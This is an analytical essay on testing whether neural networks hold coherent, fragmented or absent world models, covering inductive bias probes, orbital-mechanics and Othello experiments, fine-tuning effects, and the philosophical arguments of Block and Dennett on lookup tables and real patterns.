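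## Transfer of one model to new tasks

Someone who knows a town can use that knowledge for tasks they have never practised. If they learn that parking is free at corner D, they will expect it to be free whichever way they drive in, while someone who has only memorised routes might not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this difference, giving a trained network a few examples of a new task and examining how it generalises to other cases.

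A small set of examples can't determine the labels of other inputs, because countless rules fit it. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does better than another on average over all possible rules. A learner can only be good at the kind of rule it tends to settle on when data are scarce, and this tendency is called its *inductive bias*. A world model excludes many rules. For instance, if a label depends only on the state, two histories that reach the same state must have the same label. A network that has learned the world model should therefore tend towards rules that give such histories the same label.

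### Random labels for states

Vafa and colleagues call their test an *inductive bias probe*, although it uses the network's predictions rather than its activations. When a domain has finitely many states, they randomly label each state 0 or 1. They then fine-tune the network, continuing its training briefly on a new task, with 100 histories. Each history has the label of the state it reaches. They record the network's predictions for other histories, then repeat the process until they have done it 100 times, each time with new labels and a fresh copy of the original network. Finally, they compare the predictions for pairs of histories. They don't measure accuracy, because a state that is missing from the examples could have either label.

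Let a be the share of pairs ending in the same state that get the same prediction, and b the share of pairs ending in different states that do. The score for *respecting state* is based on a, and the score for *distinguishing state* on 1 − b. Even a perfect network gives two different states the same label half the time, since the labels are random. The published scores are therefore rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With two equally likely labels, this amounts to

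respecting state = 2a − 1

distinguishing state = 2(1 − b)

This example uses four trips through the town with four corners. East-south and south-east both end at D, while east and east-west-east both end at B. There are four ways to label the two corners with 0 or 1, so the example has four rounds, in which D's labels are 0, 0, 1, 1 and B's are 0, 1, 0, 1. In each round, the systems get only the labels for east-south and east. The table shows their predictions, assuming that a system predicts 0 for a trip when the examples give no information about it.

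| System | East-south (D) | South-east (D) | East (B) | East-west-east (B) | Respecting | Distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 0011 | 0011 | 0101 | 0101 | 1 | 1 |
| Patchwork | 0011 | 0000 | 0101 | 0101 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Map of east and west only | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 1 | 0 |
| Stored list of routes | 0011 | 0000 | 0101 | 0000 | 0 | 0.75 |

The patchwork has a separate record of D for trips through C, and the examples don't change that record. Its predictions for the two trips to D agree in two rounds out of four, and those for the two trips to B agree in all four. So a is 6/8 and the first score is 0.5. Pairs with different destinations agree in 8 cases out of 16, so b is 0.5 and the second score is 1. The coarse map merges B and D because both are on the east side. When their labels conflict, it gives both the same label, here D's.

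These scores resemble compression and distinction, but the stored list scores perfectly on those and fails here because labelling one of its entries has no effect on the others. A false map with a non-existent street east of D would still pass the probe, as long as it had a single record of each corner.

### Planets that follow the wrong law

The main experiment concerns planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict orbits very well. Isaac Newton later derived such orbits from a law of force,

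F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits had got as far as Newton.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a model could predict a position by choosing bins, much as a language model chooses the next word. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on these sequences, which totalled about 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the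 previous position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

The state here consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so Vafa and colleagues used a version of the probe for continuous quantities. The new tasks were random linear functions of the state. They compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner given the true state as input. If the oracle's answers for two situations are similar, the network's should be too. The match was poor, as the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

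They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the correct force at 1 per cent of the points on each orbit. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor, while the oracle did well with the same amount of data. In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies.

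| Sample | Formula that best fits the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, instead of one universal law.

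The evidence for five laws, and so for a fragmented world model, is weak. Each galaxy is a random sample of 1,000 points from the same test set, and all the predictions come from one fine-tuned network. No condition separates the first galaxy from the second, so the network has no cue for selecting a fragment. Some of the formulas are also barely laws. Planets in the training data have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if the regression used the same units, the formula for the second galaxy gives about 0.54 for any planet at any position. It seems more likely that no short formula fits the network's predictions, so the regression finds a different bad one each time.

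The larger test is also harder than it looks, because a planet's path hardly depends on the planet's mass. A network given only the path therefore can't infer m₁, which varies ten-thousandfold in these data, whereas the oracle receives m₁ directly. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two labelled points from every test system. They also ran a variant with two bodies of comparable mass, whose movements do reveal their masses, and the regression then gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r). This is still wrong, but the force does grow with mass and fall with distance. The network's failure on the first test, in our own solar system, is the strongest result of the experiment because masses didn't matter there. Vafa and colleagues had rescaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1.

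Three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also made mostly poor predictions when given ten labelled points per system. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model could have learned Newton's law without applying it here.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the version with random labels to two simpler domains. In the first, which they call a lattice, a traveller moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. The second is Othello. They trained five types of network on each and compared them with copies that started fine-tuning from random weights. The trained networks' top predictions were always legal on the line with five positions and legal at least 99.2 per cent of the time in Othello.

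| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The four networks listed below the transformers in the table carry a running record from one move to the next, and they outperformed the trained transformer on the line task. In Othello, learning to play did not make the transformer any better at respecting the board, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart.

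The Othello scores cover only the first ten moves of the game. In a random sample of games, two histories that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well by recognising reordered moves. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders. The scores also depend on the number of labelled histories. With 10 instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Comparing networks under the same conditions is therefore safer than treating any one score as a measure of coherence.

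Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks were using the set of legal next moves instead of the board. Different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and on the line, every position except the two ends allows all three moves. A network trained only to predict the next move might therefore treat states with the same legal moves as one state. They computed the score for distinguishing states separately for states with the same legal moves and states with different ones. For the transformer in Othello, the scores were 0.46 and 0.63, respectively. Every network in both domains scored lower on states with the same legal moves.

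A Mamba network fine-tuned to output the whole board got many boards wrong, but the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the right ones.

This pattern suggests a coarse world model more than a fragmented one. Grouping boards by their legal moves lowers only the score for distinguishing state, while fragmentation would lower the score for respecting state.

But the coarse model can't be the whole explanation. If the networks consistently grouped boards by legal moves, they would score 1 for respecting state, but in Othello none scored above 0.71. The grouping also explains very little of their failure to distinguish boards. The transformer's score was 0.624 over all pairs of different boards and 0.625 over the pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare.

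A network that plays a whole game also can't track only the set of legal moves. On the line, a traveller at the second position and one at the fourth have the same legal moves, but after one step left only the first has reached an end. A network that merged the two positions would soon produce illegal moves. These networks didn't, so they must represent the difference somewhere. The coarse grouping describes what they use when learning a new task from few examples, but their representation of the state may be much finer.

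### Performance on later tasks

A poor score matters most if it predicts poor performance on tasks that people care about. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three more tasks: which color has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, and a similar question about the edges. All three answers depend only on the board.

| Network | More discs | Top or bottom half | Edges |
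|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Transformer | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| RNN | 79.2% | 85.6% | 96.4% |
| LSTM | 90.1% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| Mamba | 93.7% | 93.1% | 98.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 97.0% | 97.6% | 99.5% |

They report that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe did better on these tasks. They combined the probe's two scores by dividing the score for respecting state by 1 minus the score for distinguishing it. Across the ten networks, trained and untrained, the correlation between this ratio and accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.96, depending on the task.

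However, they give the correlations without a sign, and their published scores show the opposite relationship. For the question about edges, those scores yield a correlation of −0.96, so networks with higher ratios tended to have lower accuracy. This is largely due to the untrained RNN. Its answers were close to random, which gave it a score of 0.99 for distinguishing boards and a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio exceeded 5. Without it, the correlation is about −0.4. Among the trained networks, the RNN has the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy on all three tasks.

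The claimed link is therefore unsupported, at least with this ratio. Comparing trained and untrained networks is more informative. Learning to predict Othello moves raised the transformer's accuracy on the first question from 75 to 96 per cent. It must have learned something about the board that carries over to new tasks, yet neither of its two scores improved.

### Ellipses instead of forces

A network that doesn't extrapolate as Newton would may still have a coherent model of orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the transformer had failed and changed three assumptions built into its design.

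They began with the bins. A transformer starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for every bin, so it has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these lists only roughly, with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). A circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. In small experiments with a point swinging back and forth, the error followed

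1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal-breaker, since a network can't compute a force without distances. This seems too strong. Their probe covered only the network's input layer, and later layers could still compute distances in some other form, as the accurate predictions suggest they do.

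Their second change was to drop the bins and use plain coordinates. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training mostly fixed this, and the network became more accurate than the best version with bins.

The third change concerned how far back the network could look. If the time step Δt is short, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

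r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t)

where a(t) is the acceleration, which points towards the sun and is proportional to 1/r². Two positions are enough. With more of them, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths, meaning the number of past positions available, and probed them for quantities from both descriptions.

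| Context length | Force (R²) | Shape and orientation of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They describe the first network as Newtonian and the second as Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately over long stretches, presumably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

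The labels rest on linear probes, which recovered both the force and the ellipse fairly well from both networks. With a context of two, the force's two components were bound to be readable in a network that predicts well, because rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a simple sum of the two input positions and the predicted next one. This doesn't apply to the force's overall strength, which the probes also recovered. The sun had the same mass in every orbit, so the Newtonian network couldn't learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues didn't edit activations to test whether the networks used the force or the ellipse to make their predictions, and they didn't run the inductive bias probe on their networks.

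Even so, the study shows why failing a test for Newtonian mechanics doesn't imply that a network's world model is incoherent. For a single planet around a fixed sun, an ellipse and the planet's place on it contain the same information as the planet's position and velocity. A Keplerian model, which uses the ellipse, is coherent and, for these orbits, correct. It would fail if a second heavy body pulled the planet off its ellipse, a case that Newton's law can handle. A network with a Keplerian model could do badly on the orbital version of the inductive bias probe, because the test tasks were linear functions of Newton's quantities and needn't be simple functions of Kepler's. The version with random labels avoids this problem because it depends only on which histories count as reaching the same state.

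Nobody has shown that the original network was Keplerian. It had a long context, which favours ellipses in the simplified experiments, but it also used bins and two different time steps. One could test this by rerunning the probe with the ellipse's shape and the planet's position on it as the postulated state. Vafa and colleagues accept that their method is limited because it requires naming a candidate state in advance, though in Othello they also tried a second candidate, the set of legal moves. Failure for every plausible candidate is much stronger evidence that a network uses heuristics than failure for one.

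### What fine-tuning does to a network

Fine-tuning changes the network that the researcher wants to examine. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it destroyed the physics in the orbital network. The researchers repeated the experiment in two ways, first fine-tuning the whole network, then keeping it fixed and training only a linear probe to predict the force. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true force over 50 test sets unlike the training data.

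| Method | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the fixed network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The low score for raw positions is evidence that the network, not the probe, did most of the computation. Internò and colleagues also compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The early layers hardly changed, but activations in the deeper layers changed a lot, and speed and distance from the sun became harder to read from them. The researchers attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could fit the examples without using much of what it had already learned.

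Their explanation seems to fit the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It fits less well with the larger test, which produced the strange formulas, because the stars in that test had many different masses. "Erased" is also too strong for what happened to speed and distance. Among the neurons that changed most, the best single-neuron correlation with them fell by only about 0.15. The fixed network didn't yield Newton's law cleanly either, since the best formula for its probe's predictions was 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term.

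Fine-tuning can also hide what a network failed to learn in its original training. Internò and colleagues trained networks to simulate a supernova, which they did badly, and linear probes on the frozen networks could hardly predict the explosion's internal energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. After full fine-tuning the correlation was 0.71, apparently because the network learned to predict the energy during the fine-tuning.

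A linear probe on a fixed network can't show whether the network uses information about forces when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues chose their test because people use such networks as starting points for new tasks. If a few hundred examples are enough to destroy a network's knowledge of forces, that knowledge is of little help to someone who fine-tunes the network in the ordinary way.

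Fine-tuning may also leave a world model intact but bypass it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two lines between cities cross. The networks received code numbers for the cities but not their coordinates. In a network trained on seven kinds of question, the activations for the cities formed a recognisable map of the world.

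Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them, mixed with some of the original data. Fine-tuning on angles also made the network much better at the other kinds of question about Atlantis, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use the new cities only for distances. Fine-tuning on distances together with another kind of question gave worse results than fine-tuning on the other kind alone. Park also trained a linear probe on ordinary cities and used it to locate the cities of Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning had included distances. A network trained with Atlantis from the beginning placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors.

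A network can have a single, readable map and still fail to put new places on it. Park suggests that the network uses the map when it answers questions, but that fine-tuning on distances changes other parts of the network. The experiments are small and don't establish the mechanism. If the suggestion is right, a failed transfer test may reflect how the network learns rather than the world model it started with. This would also be one way for fragments to form. After fine-tuning on distances, the network has usable knowledge of how far Atlantis is from other cities, but that knowledge is separate from the map it uses for everything else.

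## Degrees of coherence and the line between fragments and a lookup table

One could say that Park's network, with its map of the world and its separate knowledge of distances to Atlantis, has a world model in pieces, or that it has one world model with a list of distances attached. The case for crediting a network with a fragmented model has three premises:

1. Researchers should attribute a model to a network if the model predicts the network's successes and errors better than rivals of similar complexity do.
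2. A set of partial models, with a rule for selecting among them, sometimes predicts them better.
3. The set is much smaller than the behaviour it explains.

The first premise is about errors because we can rarely tell models apart by a network's successes. If a network gives legal turns 999 times out of 1,000, the true map, a slightly false map and a patchwork of district maps can all predict those 999, but they make different predictions about the remaining one. The second premise is a claim about actual networks, so someone has to test it case by case. The third is there to exclude lookup tables.

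The main objection is that anyone can divide any behaviour into fragments small enough to be consistent. In the town with four corners, the stored list of routes could count as 1,023 fragments, each perfectly consistent because it covers a single history. If that list is a fragmented world model, so is any lookup table, and the term is useless. The argument therefore needs a reason to stop dividing behaviour before each fragment covers only one history.

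### Block's machine of stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an extreme lookup table. He argues against the view, inspired by the Turing test, that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further reply, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

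The machine is a problem for the premise about prediction. Suppose someone tells it the story of Janet, Penny and the toy for Jack. The best short way to predict its replies is to assume that it keeps track of who has the toy, so under the premise we should attribute a model of the story to it. But the machine stores only whole conversations, and nothing in it stands for Jack or the toy.

The premise is defensible if "successes and errors" includes the results of reading and editing a system's internal states. Editing one of Block's conversations changes the replies in that conversation and no other. If the system had a model of the story, we would expect an edit to affect other conversations too. Without these results, the argument supports only a claim about outputs.

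Block also considered the objection that his machine is impossibly large. He started from an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and arbitrarily supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a claim about the concept of intelligence. Size does matter for an existing network. One with 89 million weights can't contain a table that large, though it could contain many smaller tables for common cases.

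Block suggested that his machine lacks a "richness" of processing that might involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he wished he could say more. One way to say more is to require compression. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a proposal by Dowe and Hájek that a program taking the test should also be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. Block's machine would be too large to meet this requirement.

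McDermott thinks Block dismissed the table too quickly. Software could generate the whole table by mechanically rewriting an intelligent program, so no programmer would have to think up the replies. The table would be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the original.

This is a good reply to Block's point about the programmers, but it doesn't carry over well to world models. One can rewrite the map of the four-corner town as a list of 1,023 entries just as mechanically. The street between B and D takes up two entries on the map, one for each direction, but in the list it appears as a possible next move in 511 entries, with nothing connecting them. Although the list was made from the map, it no longer has a shared record of the street, which is the thing in question.

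### Dennett's test for a real pattern

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) proposes a way to decide when a description captures something real. His example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, but random noise changed some of them, from very few in the cleanest picture to so many in the noisiest that no pattern is visible. One can transmit any such picture in 900 bits, one for the colour of each dot. According to Dennett, a picture contains a pattern if a shorter description of it exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

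For a nearly clean picture, the shorter description is the rule plus a list of exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88. The list grows with the noise. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so a plain list saves nothing once there are about 90 exceptions. A more efficient code still saves space when a quarter of the dots break the rule, because it needs about 730 bits. In the noisiest picture the rule doesn't help, and the full description is usually slightly longer than 900 bits.

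Dennett discusses lookup tables in a footnote. Someone could name the six pictures A to F and transmit only the letter F, but a system that names every possible picture needs 2⁹⁰⁰ names, and in the worst case a name is as long as the picture's full description. Labeling fragments can also make a description look shorter than it is. The label "fragment 17" is short, but the description must also include the rule for when fragment 17 operates.

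A short description of what a system does isn't evidence of anything compact inside it. Block's machine is enormous, although its behaviour is highly compressible. Dennett accepts this kind of gap for beliefs, which he thinks are real if they capture a predictive pattern in what people do, even if no structures in the brain match them one by one. Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns*, wants a stronger form of realism, in which a physical system really has a pattern only if a short program should be enough to interpret the system as having it. For a network, the program would take the activations and return the current state and the fragment in use. This requirement resembles the demand for a simple probe.

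### District maps of Manhattan

In the Manhattan experiment, the true map has 9,846 street entries, each consisting of a starting intersection, a direction and the next intersection. The shortest-path training set has 120 million tokens. Suppose, as an invented example, that the network trained on this set has 100 district maps with 15,000 entries in total. They have more entries than the true map because neighbouring districts overlap, and the maps can disagree in the overlaps.

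Measured in bits, the district maps are about 1,000 times shorter than the stored routes. Each map entry takes about 27 bits, 12 for each of its two intersections and 3 for the direction, whereas each turn in a route takes about 3. Counting an entry as equal to a turn makes the maps 8,000 times shorter, which overstates the difference.

Either ratio looks impressive, but the true map does better still. Other ways of dividing up the same city show how gradually a map turns into a table:

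| Description | Pieces | Size |
|---|---|---|
| True map | 1 | 9,846 entries |
| Hypothetical district maps | 100 | 15,000 entries |
| One set of signposts for each destination | 4,580 | about 21 million entries |
| Stored routes | 2.9 million | 120 million tokens |

Each row of the table shares less information between trips than the row above it, and no row is the obvious point at which fragments become a lookup table. So the premise about size excludes the stored routes, but almost anything that resembles a map satisfies it.

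The true map together with a list of the network's errors is a much harder description for the district maps to beat. Suppose the network gives an illegal turn once in every 1,000 turns. Recording an error then takes about 14 bits, 11 for when it happens and 3 for which wrong direction the network gives. The district maps have 5,154 more entries than the true map, and these take up about 141,000 bits. The district maps are therefore shorter only if they correctly predict more than about 10,000 errors.

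| Turns observed | True map and list of errors | District maps, if they predict every error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 283,000 bits | 410,000 bits |
| 10 million | 411,000 bits | 410,000 bits |
| 100 million | 1,690,000 bits | 410,000 bits |

A shorter description would list only the places where the district maps differ from the true map, and fewer errors could then be enough to favor it. Still, a few hundred errors may not be enough to distinguish a fragmented map from a correct map with noise. Researchers can usually collect more by having the network generate more routes. More data favors the district maps only if the errors are regular, because scattered errors must be listed under either description.

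These figures leave out the rule that selects a map, and the rule's form matters more than its length. If the network chooses a district map based only on the current intersection, the rule takes about 30,000 bits. The network then always uses the same map at a given intersection, whichever route led there, so the hundred maps never contradict each other and behave like one map, which may be false.

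The selection can produce contradictions only if it depends on something else, such as the route. A one-sentence rule is enough: "Keep using a district's map until the trip leaves its area." Two trips that enter an overlap from different sides will then use different maps there. A rule that may pick any of the hundred maps at every turn takes about 6.6 bits per turn to specify, or 6.6 million bits over a million turns, far more than it would take to list the errors.

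So a fragmented model can pass the test in principle, but the premise about better prediction may not be true of any real network trained on Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues compared their random-walk network with the true map plus misprinted turns, and rejected that explanation. They didn't compare it with a set of partial maps, and ruling out one explanation doesn't show that fragments would do better than the remaining ones.

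### Drawing the fragments before seeing the errors

A researcher who draws the districts after seeing the errors can make the districts fit them. Measuring description length gives some protection against this. A fragment drawn around one error needs 27 bits for its entry and about 11 more to specify when it applies, while recording the error itself takes 14. But this works only if researchers count the selection rule honestly, and they can easily overlook how many other districts they tried first.

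It is safer for the researcher to fix in advance the cue for each fragment, a limit on the number of fragments or a penalty for each one, the code for measuring length, and the list of rivals, which should include a true map with noise, a single false map and a coarse map. The researcher can then fit the fragments to half of the trips and predict the errors on the other half. The predictions should cover which illegal turn the network gives and what it does afterwards, because noise alone could also make errors more likely in particular places.

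McAllister notes that Dennett's criteria for real patterns include projectability as well as economy of description. A projectable pattern continues to hold in new data. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot, and says the patterns they see are real if they are right often enough to get rich.

Dennett also gives an example of a failing interpretation. Its defender says that a woman pulled the trigger because she didn't believe the gun was loaded, that she didn't believe it was loaded because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and so on. A researcher who adds another fragment after every wrong prediction would be doing the same thing.

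### Where to set the standard

Vafa and colleagues set the strictest standard, exact recovery, which a network misses if its map contains even one invented street. They present their scores as a way to measure how close a network comes to that standard, but the scores measure closeness in more than one way. The random-walk network scored 0.99 on distinction precision and 0.50 on compression, and the theory doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

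In their 2025 definition of a world model, Li and colleagues set a much lower standard, counting a probe as evidence if it does clearly better than chance. The two standards are compatible, since one concerns complete recovery and the other whether there is anything to recover. The lower standard is sensible for rejecting the claim that a network has no world model. It can't establish fragmentation, because a probe would also beat chance on a single noisy world model.

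The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, doubts that a large collection of heuristics adds up to a world model of the kind people have. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the linear-probe findings about Othello-GPT and failed, and she accepts that the network uses its internal representation of the board. But she hasn't seen evidence that this representation is abstract and easy to use. She compares the heuristics to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by piling circles on circles, and notes that the network couldn't easily adapt to a 10-by-10 board.

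Mitchell's comparison with Ptolemy may support a more generous verdict than she intends. Ptolemy's system was cumbersome and wrong about the heavens, but it was a single system from which an astronomer could calculate a planet's position on any date, so it was a false model rather than no model. The larger board is also a harsh test for a network with 60 move tokens, none of which stands for the extra squares. Mitchell's more useful general advice is to ask which questions a model should be able to answer, how easily the system can get the answers from it, and how far it should help in new situations. A fragmented model might do well on the first and badly on the other two.

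Mitchell also suspects that limited memory and slow thinking force people to form compact models, while a large network has room for an enormous number of specific rules. If she is right, premise 3 is less likely to hold for the mechanisms inside large networks than for short descriptions of what they do.

In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, says of language models that "to some extent, they do understand the world", though he concedes that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding. He finds the evidence from Othello-GPT compelling and has little doubt that networks trained on human text also build world models. He also cites the fact that a model tuned to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages.

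"To some extent" reasonably describes a partial model, but it doesn't specify which part the model has. Transfer between languages suggests shared processing, which counts against a separate table for each language, but it provides little evidence about whether a model's picture of a room or a story is consistent. Ng also repeats a familiar reply to the philosopher John Searle, that a whole system can understand something that none of its parts does, as a brain does although no neuron understands anything. This reply helps with Othello-GPT, where local rules combine to produce one board, but not with fragments that never combine.

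Others would avoid a single verdict. An unsigned *Case Study* of the Othello world model rates the evidence on five criteria, including falsifiability, the effects of interventions and the quality of the measurements, with ratings from "weak" to "partial". Separate ratings are more informative than an average, since a network can be excellent at distinguishing states but poor at treating equivalent histories alike. The same page still ends with an overall verdict, "causally suggestive", presumably because readers want one. Separate ratings seem the better way to report results, provided that the report also states which hypotheses the results exclude. Otherwise, a long list of middling scores could be consistent with almost any hypothesis.

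### Routing, safety and discovery

How much incoherence is acceptable depends on what the network is for. The shortest-path network is very good for everyday directions, because nearly all its routes are the shortest possible. The random-walk network has a far more coherent map, but it learned from trips that wander, so a passenger in a hurry would probably prefer the shortest-path network. In a city full of roadworks, the passenger would prefer the random-walk network, because detours that ruin the shortest-path network's routes hardly affect its own.

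Safety depends more on the worst case. When Vafa and colleagues replaced three quarters of the random-walk network's turns with the legal turns it assigned the lowest probability, only 51 per cent of its routes were valid, compared with 74 per cent for random replacements. An average score wouldn't reveal this weakness. A fragmented model could be safer than a more accurate network with scattered errors if a known cue shows when the fragmented model will fail. An engineer who knows that the map fails on trips entering a district from the west can send those trips to another system, but wouldn't know which trips to divert if the errors were scattered.

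Vafa and colleagues warn that incoherence is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn something hidden about the world from a network. In science, the network may be the only available source of information, which makes its errors hard to identify. If nobody had mapped a city, no one could tell which streets in a network's map were false. A fragmented model would produce contradictions, which show a scientist where to make new measurements. A coherent false model produces none, so tests of self-consistency can't detect it. A high standard of coherence is therefore useful for discovery, but the model also needs to be checked against new observations.

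An observer's purpose should therefore determine how much error is tolerable and which part of the domain matters. It is less clear that it should also determine how many models a network has. Dennett gives observers' purposes a larger role. He imagines two people interpreting a woman called Ella. Their predictions are equally good over the long run, but they disagree in particular cases, even about whether she will kill herself, and each treats the other's successes as noise. One may prefer a simple description with more errors and the other a complicated one with fewer, depending partly on how dangerous errors are. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which is right.

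Such stalemates are less likely with networks. The Bactra Review, commenting on Dennett, notes that he considers patterns in a single piece of data. For a whole statistical population, there is a technique for building a minimal model that predicts as well as any pattern in the data can, though the review says nobody had proved that this model is unique. Researchers can sample a network's behaviour repeatedly, and can also edit its activations, which Ella's interpreters can't do to Ella. Two descriptions might both fit the results of all these tests, but most pairs that predict the same ordinary outputs should predict different results for some of the tests.

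### Test results and the six verdicts

The table gives the results to expect if each verdict were true of a network throughout the domain under test. These results depend on the probes being simple, the researcher having looked for the right state, and enough repetitions to separate stable errors from noise. A real network may fit different rows for different tasks.

| Verdict | Reading and editing the state | Different routes to one state | Provoked errors | Answers to different questions | Transfer to a new task |
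|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and correct | A probe works on new kinds of route, and edits change outputs correctly | Same continuations, all valid | Very rare, even under search | Agree with each other and with the world | What it learns about a state applies after every route there |
| False | A probe works, and outputs follow the edited state by the wrong rules | Same continuations, including the same invalid ones | Recur at the same states, whatever the route | Agree with each other but not with the world | Applies after every route, but fails where the wrong rules matter |
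| Coarse | Only the broader facts are readable and editable | Same continuations, but also for states that differ | Occur where merged states require different moves | Agree on broad questions, with no basis for finer ones | Spreads to all the states that the model merges |
| Local | Both work inside a boundary stated in advance | Same continuations inside it | Cluster outside it | Agree inside it | Applies inside it |
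| Fragmented | A probe trained under one cue fails under another, and swapped activations bring the other fragment's errors | Same continuations under one cue, different ones under another | Follow the cue and fit a possible world | Agree within a fragment and conflict stably between fragments | Applies within a fragment but not across |
| Absent: stored list | No shared state to read or edit | Same continuations, as far as the entries go | Begin where the entries end | Agree only if the entries happen to | Stays with the single history |
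| Absent: stateless system | Nothing about the state is readable | Same continuations everywhere, valid or not | Easy to provoke wherever the rules restrict moves | Ignore the state altogether | Spreads to every history alike |
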